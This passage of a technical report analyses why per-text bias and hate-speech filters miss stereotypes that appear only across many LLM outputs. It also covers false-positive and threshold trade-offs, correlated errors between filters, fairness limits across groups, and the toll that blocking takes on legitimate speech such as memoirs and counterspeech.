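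The definition also created new misses. It lists national or ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of Hy4's explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. A developer who writes a policy for a language-model judge therefore has to check which groups the policy leaves out, and can't assume that naming a group is enough to protect it.

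Across all of HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of this gap came from the choice of test sentences. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the matched templates, where sentences are identical except for the group named, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points, and the low end of its margin of error was just above zero. The extra misses for women remained on these templates.

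HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial. The four models are general-purpose models used as judges, all from developers in one country, so guard models and Western models may have different gaps. A developer who already tests a filter with matched harmless sentences can look for such gaps by adding matched biased ones.

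## Can a filter that reads one text at a time find a stereotype that appears only across many?

Suppose a chatbot writes short stories about nurses for 1,000 users, one story each, and the nurse is a woman in 930 of them. In one story she misses the last bus home, and in another she argues with a surgeon about a dose. No story contains an insult or a claim about women, and each could be true of a real nurse. A filter that checks one story at a time correctly passes all 1,000.

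A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because the only sign of bias here is the number 930, which appears in none of the stories. When a filter misses a stereotype in a single passage, a careful reader can still find it there.

### Why blocking leaves the proportion unchanged

Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes story x, and let a(x) be 1 if the filter passes x and 0 if it blocks it. A user then receives x with probability

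q(x) = p(x) · a(x) / Z,

where Z is the share of all stories that pass. This is the renormalising that follows a ban on tokens, applied to whole texts. Sending the same prompt again until a story passes gives the same q(x), because every attempt comes from the same p(x).

Adding up q(x) over all the stories about women gives

share of women after filtering = share before × (pass rate for stories about women / overall pass rate).

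Suppose the filter blocks 10% of the stories for swearing, and male and female nurses swear equally often. It removes 93 stories about women and 7 about men. Of the 900 that remain, 837 are about women, which is still 93%.

The share of stories about women changes only if the filter blocks stories about one gender more often than the other. If the stories are harmless, that difference is a fault, and it may make the imbalance worse. A filter that wrongly blocked 20% of the stories about men and 5% of those about women would raise the share about women to 94%.

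Blocking could in principle produce any proportion of women to men, but the filter would have to block an unreasonable number of stories. To leave equal numbers of men and women, it would have to block 860 of the 930 stories about women. In the real US workforce, women were 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), and matching even that proportion would mean blocking about 449 of them. Nothing in the stories would indicate which ones to block. A filter that kept a running count could select them, but it would be enforcing a constraint on proportions instead of judging each text separately.

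### One gender per occupation

The nurse example is invented, but a real model has produced similar results. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) collected 201 very short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. Three language models judged the nurse's gender in each story. The average score was 0.726 for "female" and 0.017 for "male", and the remainder presumably reflects stories that didn't make the gender clear. Leaving those stories out, about 98% of the nurses were women, almost all of them called Sarah.

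Some stories in the experiment also had to begin "At the altar, the nurse and his partner". The average score for a female nurse was still 0.116. In one story, the man at the altar was Marcus, who was marrying a nurse called Sarah.

Stories with this opening were also much more likely to describe a same-sex couple than stories that began with "her partner" (scores of 0.199 and 0.007). Some filters block too much text about gay people. Such a filter would therefore block stories about male nurses more often than stories about female nurses, adding to the imbalance.

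The same concentration appears in many other jobs. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models generate more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini 2.5.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the dominant gender in the profiles was the minority gender in the real workforce. Women are about 20% of US software developers, for example, but 85% of the software developers in Gemini's profiles. A filter trained on stereotypes would be unlikely to flag any of those profiles, since a female software developer contradicts the stereotype.

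### Reference letters and self-descriptions

Differences in wording can be just as hard to find in a single text. For *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) took Wikipedia biographies and made a male and a female version of each by swapping names and gendered words. From these they obtained 6,028 usable reference letters with ChatGPT and 4,228 with Alpaca, a smaller open model.

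A classifier then labelled each sentence "agentic" if it presented the person as a leader or someone who takes the initiative, and "communal" if it stressed kindness or cooperation. The team compared the share of agentic sentences in letters for men and women using

t = (average for men − average for women) / standard error.

The results were 10.5 for ChatGPT and 8.4 for Alpaca, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. In one pair based on the same biography, the woman was "great to work with" and the man was "a standout in the industry".

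These values are so high partly because there were thousands of letters. If half of ChatGPT's letters were for men, a t of 10.5 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.27 standard deviations. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a random letter for a man would be more agentic than a random letter for a woman about 58% of the time. A filter reading only one letter could do little better than guess whether the candidate's gender had influenced it, yet a committee reading hundreds of such letters could still end up favouring men.

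The models also added details that weren't in the biographies. In ChatGPT's letters for women, these invented passages were even less agentic than the letters as a whole. The classifier was trained on examples that ChatGPT had written, so what it labels "agentic" depends partly on how ChatGPT uses the term.

Praise can also form a stereotype when it is repeated across many texts. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. They looked for words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for white people or men. These words included "petite", "delicate" and "silky" for Asian women, and "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. None of the distinguishing words the paper lists for either model had a negative sentiment score.

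A blocklist containing "petite" or "strength" would be useless, because both are ordinary words that fit many people. The harm that Cheng and colleagues describe comes from repetition. If nearly every Black woman in a model's output is described as resilient, readers see one type of person instead of many.

After the team removed pronouns and explicit references to identity, a simple classifier could identify the group from the remaining words with 96% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. These figures may overstate how well it performed, because it apparently tested each group against all the others. For one group in 15, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 93% of the time. Some of the distinguishing words, such as "afro" or "freckles", are also reasonable descriptions of appearance.

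### Stories and debates in several languages

The letters and descriptions came from older models, but *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in 23 recent ones. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as being Jewish, and a situation, such as going to a job interview, and the model invented the rest. With 79 characteristics and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, which makes about 650,000 stories across all the models.

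Three language models then extracted the main character's age, gender, religion, job and other details from each story. The team looked for details that appeared unusually often together, using a measure called lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b).

If 6% of all characters work in finance but 15% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 2.5. The team kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580. It then asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

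All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model linked non-binary characters to the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance. One story about a Jewish banker is unobjectionable, so a filter that checks each story separately should let it through. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations despite scoring 99.7% on BBQ, a test of stereotyped answers.

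With this cut-off, the method also misses some patterns. Suppose women are half of all main characters and 93% of nurses. The lift is 0.93 / 0.50 = 1.86, so the method would discard the nurse example. A detail that appears in half of all stories can't have a lift above 2, however strongly it is tied to one job.

About half of the harmful associations that models produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so an audit in English alone would miss many of them. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes tended to reduce harmful associations, but encouraging them to write diverse and inclusive characters didn't. An instruction can work where a filter can't, because it changes p(x), the distribution the stories are drawn from.

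*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) looks for a pattern in who gets an unfavourable role. Each prompt asked a model to write a debate between a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one, choosing a group for each from a list of Westerners, Arabs, Indians, South Asians and Africans. The team wrote 8,400 prompts in seven languages about women's rights, terrorism, religion and economic "backwardness", shuffled the order of the groups, and collected 100,800 debates from four models.

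GPT-4o made the stereotyped expert an Arab in 89.3% of its English debates about terrorism, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 99.5%. The chosen group often changed with the language. Llama 3 70B gave Indians the stereotyped role in 13.3% of English debates about women's rights but 70.6% of Hindi ones.

Saeed and colleagues compare these figures with 20%, the share each of the five groups would receive by chance. But the prompt specifies a "stereotyped" group, so a model's answer may describe a known stereotype instead of showing the model's own bias. The groups also overlap, because Indians are South Asians, so an even split is not a suitable baseline. In the published results, the separate "South Asian" option received 0% of both roles throughout.

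Many of these debates contain openly demeaning arguments, so a filter could catch some of them individually. If it caught 30% of them regardless of the group, Arabs would still have the stereotyped role in 89.3% of GPT-4o's remaining debates about terrorism.

### Stated identity and indirect cues

A model can also be biased in how it responds to different users. *Dialect vs Demographics* compares users who state their race with users whose dialect suggests it. Some prompts began "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others didn't mention race but made the request in African American English. The paper used similar prompts for white and Singaporean users. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B then completed 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics for each type of user.

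Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a man who said he was Black than one who said he was white, but the gap was 0.6 points when dialect was the only cue. The paper concludes that the model becomes more cautious when a user states his identity, but not when only his dialect suggests it.

That explanation doesn't fit most of the 1,743 refusals, because only 38 explicitly declined to answer. The others were mostly evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The prompts that stated an identity also mentioned a job and the dialect prompts didn't, so comparing the two is imperfect. The gap between users who said they were Black and those who said they were white is stronger evidence, because those prompts differ by one word.

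A 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the group, but made negative judgements when only dialect features suggested it. An output filter can't detect this kind of unequal treatment because it doesn't have the reply that a different user would have received.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause inside the model. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training that makes a model more helpful and less likely to cause harm. In some prompts, they asked directly whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver". In others, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

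| Task | Biased answers before alignment | Biased answers after alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a stated link | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pair the words | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated open agreement with the stereotype but made the biased pairings more common. One pairing of "black" with "revolver" doesn't show bias, since an unbiased model would choose it half the time, so the bias can be detected only by counting many answers.

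The team also examined how the smaller Llama 3 8B represents "black" and "white" internally. In the pairing task, the aligned version represented the words mainly as colours, while the version without alignment represented both colour and race. The team thinks the aligned model's safeguards don't engage because it doesn't detect that the question could be about race. When the prompts to the 70B model used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", biased pairings fell to 38.5%.

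To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of the two words with one taken from the text "Race: black and white". The aligned 8B model's rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced the rate to 42.4%. But at least some of these examples discussed unfair treatment at work, so they may have taught the model to avoid prejudice as well as to recognise race.

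The study covers one family of models and two unusually ambiguous words. People also associate "black" with bad things for reasons unrelated to race, as in "a black mood". Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial.

### How many samples does an audit need?

An auditor can look for unequal treatment with paired prompts, which are identical except for one detail such as a name or dialect. In the earlier example of reference letters, 55% of those for men and 30% of those for women mentioned leadership. With 100 letters for each gender, that gap has a margin of error of

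1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.13.

The true gap is therefore probably between 12 and 38 points. With only 20 letters for each gender, the margin would be 30 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

Paired prompts don't help with the nurse stories, because the users never mention gender. The auditor instead has to generate many stories from the same prompt and count the women. If their share is p̂ in n stories, a simple 95% interval is

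p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

| Stories | Women | Interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 88.0% to 98.0% |
| 400 | 372 | 90.5% to 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 930 | 91.4% to 94.6% |

Quadrupling the number of stories halves the margin of error. With 100 stories, the interval only just excludes the real US figure of 87.3%. But the simple formula is unreliable for shares near 100%, and the more reliable Wilson interval runs from 86.3% to 96.6%, which includes the US figure. An auditor would need several hundred stories to be confident that the model exaggerates the share of women in nursing.

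Far fewer samples are enough to reject an even split. If men and women were equally likely, nine or more women in ten stories would occur only about 1% of the time. The number of samples an audit needs therefore depends on which proportion it tests against.

Each story should come from a separate conversation. Van der Linden and colleagues did this so that a model couldn't balance one profile against the last. The labels need checking too. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used software to infer characters' gender from their names, and it was right for 98.8% of 3,000 stories they labelled by hand. But if the software mistook even 1.2% of the 930 female nurses for men, it would add 11 women to the count of 70 men.

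Broad audits also produce false alarms. Testing 1,000 associations at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 50 by chance even in an unbiased model. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore used a stricter test.

### Choosing the reference proportion

Counting can show that 93% of the nurses are women, but someone has to choose what the share should be. The table applies a tolerance of 10 percentage points to three possible reference shares, using US figures for 2025.

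| Reference | Share of women | Distance from 93% | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 87.3% | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 43 points | No |
| All employed people | 47.1% | 45.9 points | No |

More stories would make the 93% more precise, but someone would still have to choose which row to use. Matching the workforce gives an accurate picture of nursing but repeats an imbalance that many people would like to change. Equal numbers show readers that men can be nurses but make male nurses look about four times as common as they are. Van der Linden and colleagues call labour statistics "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal".

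Their results on pay show why labour statistics can't be the right target for everything. In the occupations they could compare, the actual median pay gap in favour of men was $7,592 a year, but three of the four models usually gave men and women in the same job identical salaries. To match the statistics, a developer would have to make those models assign lower salaries to the women they invented. Few developers would want that, even if they used the same statistics to decide how many invented nurses should be women.

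The choice can even reverse the direction of the bias. Chen and colleagues had ten models write 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. Every model underrepresented men compared with US labour statistics, by an average of 14 to 29 percentage points. But when the occupations were ranked by the share of women in each model's stories, every model's ranking was closer to people's stereotypes of the jobs than to the real workforce. A developer who looked only at the averages would add men in every occupation, which could leave the stereotyped ranking intact.

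Reference figures also differ between countries and kinds of writing. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's gender patterns when asked about them, but favour men when they write media content in local languages. One of its comparisons is with US prime-time television and family films, in which 80.5% of working characters are male. A model that matched that figure would reflect existing fiction but greatly overstate men's share of the workforce.

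An auditor who chooses labour statistics still has to decide which category fits the character. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares "scientist" with all US workers in the life, physical and social sciences. The share of women varies between those fields, so a story about a physicist and one about a psychologist would need different reference figures. The choice of figure also depends on the purpose of the text. A hospital that wants realistic characters for staff training has good reason to use 87.3% for the nurses it portrays, while a publisher of careers books for children may reasonably prefer 50%.

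## Can a threshold or a combination of filters avoid both errors?

A developer who filters texts one at a time has to choose a threshold, which determines how many harmless texts the filter blocks for each biased text it catches. No threshold avoids both errors unless the filter scores every biased text above every harmless one. Combining filters can reduce both errors, but only if the filters make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

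### What a threshold can change

Lowering a filter's threshold can only add texts to the flagged set, so it can reduce misses but can't reduce false positives and may increase them.

Changing how a classifier is trained can have a similar effect. In the comparison of bias detectors described earlier, Majumdar and colleagues trained each classifier with and without extra weight on under-represented labels. The extra weight cut GPT-2 large's false-negative rate from 11.0% to 2.9% but raised its false-positive rate from 29.5% to 55.0%. The trade-off was better for DeBERTa-v2-XL, whose false-negative rate fell from 7.5% to 4.7% while its false-positive rate rose from 20.3% to 22.5%.

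A threshold is also less useful if many texts have nearly the same score. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares a small classifier, LeanGuard, with a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Their average F1 scores were similar (82.9 and 82.1), but when Na set each threshold to allow only a small false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught far more of the harmful texts.

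This happens because the reasoning model's scores cluster near 0 and 1. If 3% of harmless texts score 0.99, along with most of the harmful ones, a developer who can accept a false-positive rate of only 1% has to set the threshold above 0.99 and miss most of the harmful texts. Na tested for harmful content in general, so the gap may differ for bias.

### Putting a price on each error

A developer can choose a threshold by deciding how bad each error is. The method comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and consists of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a text is biased, C_FP the cost of a wrong block and C_FN the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP and passing it has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

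p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. In the opposite case, it is 0.8. A publisher of children's stories might choose 0.2, and the maker of a writing tool for novelists might choose 0.8.

The harm done by wrongly flagging a text also depends on what the software does with it. If the software rewrites the text instead of blocking it, an unnecessary rewrite might do a tenth of the harm of a wrong block. With the harm of a miss unchanged, the threshold would then fall from 0.2 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 4), or about 0.02.

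The rule requires calibrated scores, meaning about 20% of the texts with a score of 0.2 are biased. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 collections and found they tended to be overconfident. One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the total z behind each score by a constant before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. This makes the threshold more meaningful, but it doesn't make the filter better at telling biased texts from harmless ones, because the order of the texts stays the same.

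Even well-calibrated scores can become badly wrong when the share of biased text changes. About 70% of the texts that Majumdar and colleagues collected were biased. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on such a collection, and a developer then uses it on replies of which 1% are biased. If the biased and harmless texts are otherwise of the same kinds, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.70 / 0.30).

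A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, now corresponds to a probability of only about 4%. The developer would have to set the classifier's threshold at about 0.98 to apply the cost rule's probability threshold of 0.2.

### Why most flags are wrong when bias is rare

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are biased. The table applies the error rates that Majumdar and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 with a written policy and for DeBERTa-v2-XL, their best trained classifier.

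| Detector | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Biased replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 18.4% | 44.0% | 56 | about 1,820 | 3% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 22.5% | 4.7% | 95 | about 2,230 | 4% |

On the test collection, where about three quarters of the texts were biased, the same error rates gave a precision of 90% for Llama Guard and 92% for DeBERTa. DeBERTa catches far more of the biased replies than Llama Guard does, but this hardly improves precision when there are 99 harmless replies for every biased one.

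With error rates like these, using no filter could be better. If a wrong block counts as 1 and a miss as 4, the errors from passing everything add up to 400, compared with about 2,000 for Llama Guard and about 2,250 for DeBERTa. At these settings, Llama Guard is worth using only if a miss is at least 33 times as bad as a wrong block, and DeBERTa only if it is at least 23 times as bad.

The real figures should be less extreme, because the harmless test texts are unusually difficult. They come from collections built to study bias, so many mention a social group or discuss a prejudice, while most chatbot replies are about things like recipes and spreadsheets. Suppose 5% of harmless replies are as difficult as the test texts and Llama Guard flags only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate would be about 1%, and its precision would rise from 3% to 36%, so most flags would still be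 wrong.

Ordinary tweets provide better evidence about rare targets, although they aren't chatbot replies and the target here, hate speech, is usually more open than stereotyping. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled 240,000 randomly chosen tweets, of which 0.7% were hateful on average. Detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, had a mean of 87.2% on the short test sentences of HateCheck and 40% on academic collections, but only 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop is due to rarity, since even a random ranking scores higher when more of the texts are hateful. Still, the best detector for each language or country had no threshold that gave both precision and recall (the share of hateful tweets caught) above 50%.

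*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found the same trade-off in 540,000 labelled tweets. Under Twitter's policy, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Many of the false positives were rude or profane tweets that attacked no protected group, and others quoted hateful remarks without endorsing them. GPT-5.1, given a written definition, caught a large share of the hateful tweets but had very low precision.

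### Combining filters

Suppose a developer runs three filters on every reply. They have false-positive rates of 2%, 5% and 8%, and invented false-negative rates of 60%, 40% and 30%. If any one of them can block a reply and their errors are independent, a harmless reply gets through only if all three pass it. The combined false-positive rate is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 14.3%.

A biased reply gets through only if all three filters miss it, which happens 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 7.2% of the time. Adding filters in this way reduces misses but blocks more harmless text.

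Requiring all three filters to agree before blocking a reply makes wrong blocks very rare, at 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.008%, but catches only 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 16.8% of biased replies. A cascade of a small classifier and a judge also requires agreement, so it misses any biased reply that either one misses.

A majority vote, which flags text when at least two of the three filters flag it, looks much better, with a false-positive rate of 0.64% and a false-negative rate of 39.6%. The second filter alone misses about as much biased text but wrongly flags nearly eight times as much harmless text. So a combination can do better than any of its filters if their errors are independent.

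But errors are rarely independent. If one filter wrongly flags a harmless sentence because it contains the word "gay", the others may too. The table compares independence with the opposite extreme, in which the filters' flags overlap completely, so the more lenient filters pass any text that a stricter one passes.

| Rule for blocking | False positives, independent | Misses, independent | False positives, full overlap | Misses, full overlap |
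|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one filter | 14.3% | 7.2% | 8% | 30% |
| At least two | 0.64% | 39.6% | 5% | 40% |
| All three | 0.008% | 83.2% | 2% | 60% |

When the three filters overlap fully, each rule for combining them gives the same result as one filter alone, so running the other two adds no benefit. Under the rule that any filter can block, full overlap reduces wrong blocks from 14.3% to 8% but raises misses from 7.2% to 30%.

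Real filters fall between these extremes. The training-data audit described earlier found moderate agreement between a list of mostly sexual words and two guard models, but agreement on flags doesn't show how often the systems make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared mistakes directly. Nine language models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

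effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. Unanimous agreement is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

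Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and the task was not bias detection, so the correlation between bias filters could be higher or lower. Using models from different companies may not be enough to reduce this correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. A developer can check for shared errors by counting how often the filters make the same mistakes on labelled replies.

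### Why two groups can't always be treated equally

A filter's errors can also fall unequally on different groups, and some of this inequality is unavoidable. Let π be the share of texts about a group that are biased, and PPV the filter's precision on them. Out of N texts, the filter catches πN(1 − FNR) biased ones. For each of these, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV harmless ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − π)N harmless texts gives

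FPR = (π / (1 − π)) · ((1 − PPV) / PPV) · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different values of π but the same precision and false-negative rate, this formula requires their false-positive rates to differ.

In the forum comments released by Borkan and colleagues, raters judged about 28% of the comments mentioning homosexuality toxic and about 14% of those mentioning women. Here is what an imperfect toxicity filter could do with them if it missed 20% of the toxic comments about each group:

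| | Comments mentioning homosexuality | Comments mentioning women |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate if precision is 80% for both | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Precision if the false-positive rate is 5% for both | 86% | 72% |

If the filter is equally precise for both groups, it is more than twice as likely to block a harmless comment about gay people as one about women. Equalising the error rates instead makes a flag on a comment about women less reliable than a flag on one about gay people. The developer could equalise both precision and the false-positive rate by letting the false-negative rates differ. But to cut the false-positive rate for comments about gay people from 7.8% to 3.3% without changing precision, the filter would have to miss about two thirds of the toxic comments about them.

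*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

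Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without assuming any threshold. Applied to text, their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that biased texts have the same average score x in both groups, and that harmless texts have the same average score y in both. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of biased texts, so

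π = πx + (1 − π)y.

Rearranging gives π / (1 − π) = y / (1 − x). The right side is the same for both groups, so π must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect filter, with x = 1 and y = 0, because the rearrangement would then divide by zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares.

These results don't make every gap in error rates between groups unavoidable. In matched test sentences that differ only in the group named, each group has the same share of biased sentences, so unequal shares can't explain a gap. The unavoidable gap can also be small when bias is rare. Suppose 1% of replies about one group and 0.5% of replies about another are biased. A filter that has 80% precision and misses 20% of biased replies for both groups would have false-positive rates of about 0.2% and 0.1%.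 A gap of several percentage points would then come mostly from faults in the filter.

### Setting a different threshold for each group

A developer could give each group its own threshold. This works well when the filter ranks texts about a group correctly but scores all of them too high, as Perspective's original version did with template sentences containing "gay". A higher threshold for sentences with that word could have prevented many wrong blocks with few extra misses.

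The case for separate thresholds is weaker if the scores are already calibrated. The threshold that minimizes expected harm is then the same for every group, unless a miss or a wrong block does more harm for some groups than for others. Choosing a lower threshold for text about women, for example, implies that missing bias against women does more harm than other misses, or that wrongly blocking text about women does less harm than other wrong blocks. A developer might have good reasons to believe this, but equal treatment alone doesn't justify it. The software would also need to identify the group correctly and have a rule for texts that mention several groups.

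Which group needs the adjustment can depend on which prompts are compared. Hao and colleagues examined a filter that blocked the 5% of generated images with the highest scores for sexual content. Among images from prompts that didn't specify gender, it blocked 4.8% of those showing feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of those showing masculine-presenting people. But on matched prompts, such as "a female doctor sits in an office" and the same prompt for a man, it blocked 1.2% of the images for women and 2.4% of those for men. Raising the threshold for images of women would have narrowed the first gap and widened the second. Hao and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that limits both harmful images and differences between groups, but the developer still has to decide which difference to measure.

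### Sending flagged text to people

A filter with poor precision can still help human reviewers decide what to read. In the 2026 Twitter audit, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. A reviewer who read only those would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with about one in 345 when reading at random.

Finding the remaining hateful posts takes much more reviewing. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian tweets, found that reviewing the top 1% of posts would catch 60% of the hateful ones, but catching 76% would mean reviewing 10%. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review system for eight languages, with three people checking each selected tweet. Preventing 80% of users' engagement with hateful tweets would require about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 16.6%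 of revenue.

The first target is cheaper because most hateful tweets get little attention, so reviewers can concentrate on the few that spread widely. A chatbot's developer can't save money this way, because each reply usually has only one reader. Few users would wait for a reviewer before seeing a reply, and many would object to a stranger reading their conversation. It is more practical to have people review a sample of past replies, with users' permission. This can reveal the filter's mistakes and help the developer choose a better threshold.

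### Using a better detector

A better detector can reduce both errors at once. It also makes the conflict between groups less important. If precision in the forum-comment example rose from 80% to 99%, with misses still at 20%, the gap in false-positive rates would shrink from 4.5 percentage points to 0.2.

However, when bias is rare, a filter needs a very low false-positive rate. If 1% of replies are biased, a filter that catches 80% of the biased replies needs a false-positive rate of about 0.2% to reach 80% precision, which is about a ninetieth of Llama Guard's rate on the difficult test texts. Detectors newer than GPT-5.1, or a classifier trained on a product's own replies, may get closer, but a developer would need thousands of labelled harmless replies to measure such a low rate reliably.

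Disagreement between people about what is hateful also limits how accurate a better detector can be. In the 2026 audit, three trained annotators labelled each tweet and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. A detector that matched one annotator perfectly would still make many mistakes by the standards of the other two.

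## What does filtering cost in expression?

A false-positive rate counts a blocked cake recipe and a blocked memoir as one error each, even though another recipe is easy to find and the memoirist may have no other accurate way to describe what happened. Because filters react to particular words and themes, most of the harm falls on writing that needs those words and themes.

### Writing that needs hostile words

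Some legitimate speech requires offensive or sensitive language. A novelist may have to write bigoted dialogue for a bigoted character. A history teacher explaining a boycott needs to quote its slogans, and a witness at an employment tribunal has to repeat what her manager called her. Sex education can't avoid the word "sex", one of the most frequent matches for Shutterstock's blocklist. People in therapy may need to describe abuse in detail. Because a chatbot that can't discuss sensitive subjects may make a poor therapist, Kim, Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on real therapy sessions in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026).

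Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Jews are born greedy" uses a stereotype, while "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it to reject it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could tell the difference, using hateful statements paired with replies by human experts. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies, and GPT-4 wrongly classified 8.9% as hate speech.

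GPT-4's errors came largely from failing to distinguish use from mention. Across replies to hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of those it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors, and newer models probably make fewer. Fiction is harder to classify because a good novelist may never state that the villain is wrong.

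The action a filter takes also matters. Take this invented passage from a memoir:

"In 1971 I applied to the engine works. The foreman said, 'We don't hire girls. They cry when a machine jams.' I have mended machines for forty years."

| Action | The foreman's words afterwards | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Block | None, because the whole passage is gone | The writer has no account of what happened |
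| Mask | "We don't hire [removed]. They cry when a machine jams." | The reader can't tell whom he refused to hire, and may imagine a slur he never used |
| Neutral rewrite | "We hire people who stay calm when a machine jams." | He sounds reasonable, and she seems to have lost the job because of her temperament |

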